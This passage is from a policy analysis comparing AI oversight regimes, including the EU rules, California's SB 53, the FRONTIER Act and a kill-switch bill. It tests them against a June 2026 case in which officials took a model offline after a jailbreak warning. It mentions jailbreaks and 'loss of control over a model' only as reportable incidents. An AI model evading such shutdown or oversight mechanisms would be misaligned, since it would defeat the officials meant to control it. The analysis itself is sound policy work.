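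| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Much the same as California's | Published frameworks and incident reports | Developers report incidents within 72 hours | Fines only | Higher state courts |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Secretary of Commerce | Whether a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A stated basis at first, then a full written finding | An order takes effect at once | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |

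### The EU and the states

The EU's law is the only enacted one in the table that lets officials themselves order a model off the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can act where "necessary and appropriate", which is a broad standard, but it must give its reasons and normally hear the developer first. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the developer soon afterwards and review its decision.

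The Commission also has an open policy of treating developers differently according to trust. In guidelines from July 2025, it said it would trust developers more if they sign the EU's code of practice and keep to it. It would focus on checking that they follow the code, and might consider their commitments when setting a fine. Developers that comply another way should expect more requests for information and access to their models.

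Under this policy, trust changes how closely the Commission watches a company, but not the company's legal duties. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, can expect more questions but keeps the right to sell its models in Europe. Developers also know in advance how to earn lighter supervision. But a signatory with well-written documents may get less attention than its conduct deserves, so the policy depends on the Commission checking what signatories do.

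California gives its officials much less power. SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final law also dropped a plan to let the attorney general write rules. Instead, a state department sends recommendations to the legislature.

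*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and has government bodies check it. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

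SB 53 carries little risk of a repeat of June because it doesn't let officials block a release, out of spite or for any other reason. But this means the state can't stop a model whose developer exactly follows an inadequate framework. The quality of the checking also depends on the people who do it. The Carnegie report calls for a stronger supply of evaluators, and its list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

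New York and Illinois (SB 315) have adopted frameworks modelled on California's. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that checks a developer's safety claims and practices. Fathom, an advocacy group, wants a competitive market of them. The most detailed plan is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would work like this:

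1. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security licenses an IVO after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.
2. Each of the largest developers hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened first.
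4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill provides no method for weighing them. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about a model that would help thousands of hospitals repair their software but slightly raise the chance of an attack on a power grid. The result would therefore depend heavily on which IVO the developer had hired.

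An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives it a reason to be strict, even though the developer is its customer. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence is their main incentive to be careful. The bill sets no specific fine for a developer that rejects an IVO's recommendation, although the under secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

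Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers the bill the most promising in Congress because it avoids fixing technical standards in law, so an IVO can change its tests when models change. However, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a serious practical objection. The bill introduces the under secretary in a one-sentence definition, then gives that official 180 days to write three sets of regulations. The only fees it provides for fund a register of developers.

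Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was better on this point. It would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be checked every six months by licensed auditors.

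### The 72-hour report and the emergency order

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so it could take three weeks to decide without missing the deadline. Developers would also have 72 hours to report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody would not normally count.

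The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

The secretary could act on such a risk in two stages, with or without a warning from an IVO. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

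A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and the order would lapse a week after that decision unless a final order replaced it. At the hearing, the secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, and would not need the under secretary's agreement to issue or keep an order. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional.

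The AI Kill Switch Act would give a comparable power to the Department of Homeland Security. Under the bill, developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, which is the requirement California had dropped. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June dispute and the July attack on Hugging Face, but the bill may not cover the attack. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expressly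 covers a developer's internal use of its models.

### The bills in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Obernolte and Trahan split the Great American AI Act into smaller bills. Eleven of them passed the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

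Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, may also stop working together on the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this provision targets. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

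Overriding state law would weaken accountability by leaving fewer officials able to act when the federal government doesn't. The original bill partly offsets this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, but they could not order the secretary to issue or lift an emergency order.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but with only 56 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A federal law in 2027 would therefore need considerable Republican support, and probably Trump's signature.

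### How much power officials should have

Sexton, writing for Third Way, wants someone to decide whether each frontier model is safe before it is released, and to block those that fail. Either the Commerce Department's testing centre or IVOs could do this. He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it lets a secretary act on an IVO's warning but never requires anyone to decide whether a model is safe, so a model can be released without an official verdict.

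The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to what Sexton wants. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to review them and could take another 30. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

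Sexton acknowledges that mandatory vetting would give every future administration a lawful way to do what officials improvised in June. The public could also find it harder to notice, because blocking a model before release is less likely to cause an outcry than withdrawing one that people already use. Sexton's proposal would need a published standard and an independent appeal to be much safer than the present arrangement.

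The Center for American Progress would give the president a narrower power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose what it had done, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. Officials could not avoid these conditions by using export controls, because the conditions would apply whatever law they used.

This approach accepts that some dangerous models will reach the public before anyone acts, so it suits open-weight models poorly, because nobody can recall them. The congressional check is also limited, because a president could veto an attempt to override his own order. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

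In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) mainly calls for published thresholds and deadlines. She accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and compares it to export rules on encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that made a product subject to export controls but kept its assessment methods secret. She thinks it could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review.

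In her scheme, officials would have a deadline for choosing one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. They would explain their decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

That default protects a developer from an agency that never answers, but it could also let a dangerous model be released because the agency was short of staff. The American AI Security Act has a similar provision. Congress could reduce that risk by funding enough reviewers and allowing one short extension for a specific, written reason.

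*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary exchange. Developers could choose oversight by one of several government-authorised private bodies. In return, courts could not hold them liable in tort, the law of compensation for harm, when customers misused their models. With several competing bodies, the government could compare methods, and one bad body would not control the whole industry. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper and has since joined OpenAI.

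Victims would bear the cost. If a customer misused a certified model and caused a hospital's systems to fail, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses, even if the developer could have prevented the damage cheaply. Developers would also have a reason to choose the least demanding private body, although Ball includes safeguards against this. The FRONTIER Act also uses private checkers, but it would require the largest developers to hire an IVO and would protect the IVO from lawsuits rather than the developer.

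Some people oppose any official power to approve or block models. One reason is Cairncross's warning that regulation soon goes out of date, and another is Ball's worry about political pressure on a licensing body. The events of June 2026 support Ball's worry, but they also make the opponents' conclusion harder to defend. Officials took Fable 5 offline even though no statute gave them the power to approve it. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Without a law designed for this, officials who believe there is an emergency will probably use whichever existing law has the fewest conditions.

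### The June case under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, had been fully in force when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. After Amazon's warning two days later, the case could have gone as follows:

1. The under secretary could have asked Anthropic's IVO for an urgent assessment. It would already have had access to the company's systems, so officials could have heard from someone other than Anthropic and Amazon.
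2. To act on 12 June, Secretary Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's manner on the telephone would not have been a ground for an order.
3. He would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong and give it a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent. The bill sets no minimum notice, so he might still have claimed that 90 minutes was enough.
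4. The order would have had to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", state when he would lift it, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. He could have restricted only certain cyber requests and left the rest of Fable 5 available.
5. Anthropic could have applied for a hearing and separately asked him to lift the order.

At the hearing, the argument would have been about Amazon's evidence. A cyber risk counts under this part of the bill only if the model gives help that "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed out that GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities. Officials could have replied that the bill's specific exception for public information covers only sources other than general-purpose AI models. Pointing to the vulnerabilities that were already known would have been a better defence, if Anthropic could find the same details in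 ordinary security databases.

Officials would have struggled to connect that evidence to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Intelligence that a China-linked group was using Mythos 5 to prepare an attack might have made a stronger case. But the bill would require the secretary to give the developer everything he relied on, and it makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. Officials would have had to reveal the intelligence or defend the order without it. Congress could fix this by letting officials show the classified evidence to a judge and give the company an unclassified summary.

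The timetable would have helped Anthropic much less than the evidence rules. If it had applied on 12 June, the secretary would have had until 26 June to answer Anthropic's request to lift the order and until 12 July to decide the hearing. The provisional order could then have stayed in force until 19 July without a final order for a court to review. The real controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, so they could have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence was adequate.

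Anthropic also might not have been able to go to court early by alleging retaliation. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the emergency power and to the secretary's authority, but it doesn't clearly cover a claim that he used a valid power to punish a critic.

Officials might also have avoided the FRONTIER Act. It would be the only lawful way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models. He could have argued that export-control law still applied. Anthropic could have replied that the jailbreak was a substantial part of the real reason, and the bill would have let it take that argument directly to a federal court. The company could then have reached a judge sooner than if officials had followed the bill's own procedure for restricting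 a model.

The list of Mythos customers would have remained largely outside the process, because giving a model to 50 undeclared organisations is not in itself an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials thought it breached export rules, they would still have needed to say which rule.

### The June case under De Mooy's rules

De Mooy's rules would have changed events before the release. If they had applied throughout spring 2026, with a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have known from the published list of capabilities that both models needed a review, and both sides would have known the day it began.

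Before 9 June, officials would have had to choose one of the five results for Fable 5. The Commerce Department had found no significant concerns in its testing, so they would probably have allowed the release, perhaps on condition that Anthropic report serious jailbreaks within a day. A written decision would have settled whether the government had approved the model, which the two sides still dispute. If officials had not decided in time, Anthropic could have released Fable 5 without being accused of ignoring them.

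Published criteria for early access would have been just as useful for Mythos. Officials who objected to SK Telecom would have had to say which criterion it failed and show at least an unclassified summary of the evidence. The developer could have argued that the alleged links to China were false or irrelevant. But the government would have had the stronger case if the rules required the developer to submit every name in advance and it had added about 50 organisations without doing so.

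Any restriction after Amazon's warning would have reversed a written decision, so officials would have had to explain what they had learned from the jailbreak that their own testers had not known three days earlier. Anthropic had already told them that someone would probably find a jailbreak, so the existence of one would not have been enough. They would have needed to show that this one gave attackers significantly more help than expected, then name the law they were using and send Anthropic their evidence. The public would have learned promptly of the restriction and the reason for it.

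Anthropic could have appealed by comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 under the same published standard. If the two gave attackers similar help, officials would have had to restrict both, restrict neither or identify a relevant difference.

But De Mooy doesn't say which authority would hear the appeal or how quickly. Another department whose head the president could fire might hesitate to overrule a decision the White House supported. Her rules would also let officials cite export-control law as their authority, which allows only narrow court review. The rules would have produced a much better record of the June decision, but they wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone independent could reverse it.

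Congress could add that guarantee by making officials persuade a judge soon after they act. The temporary restraining order is a suitable model. When a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. If the same limit had applied to the June directive, officials could have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June, but they would have needed a judge's agreement to keep it offline after 26 June.
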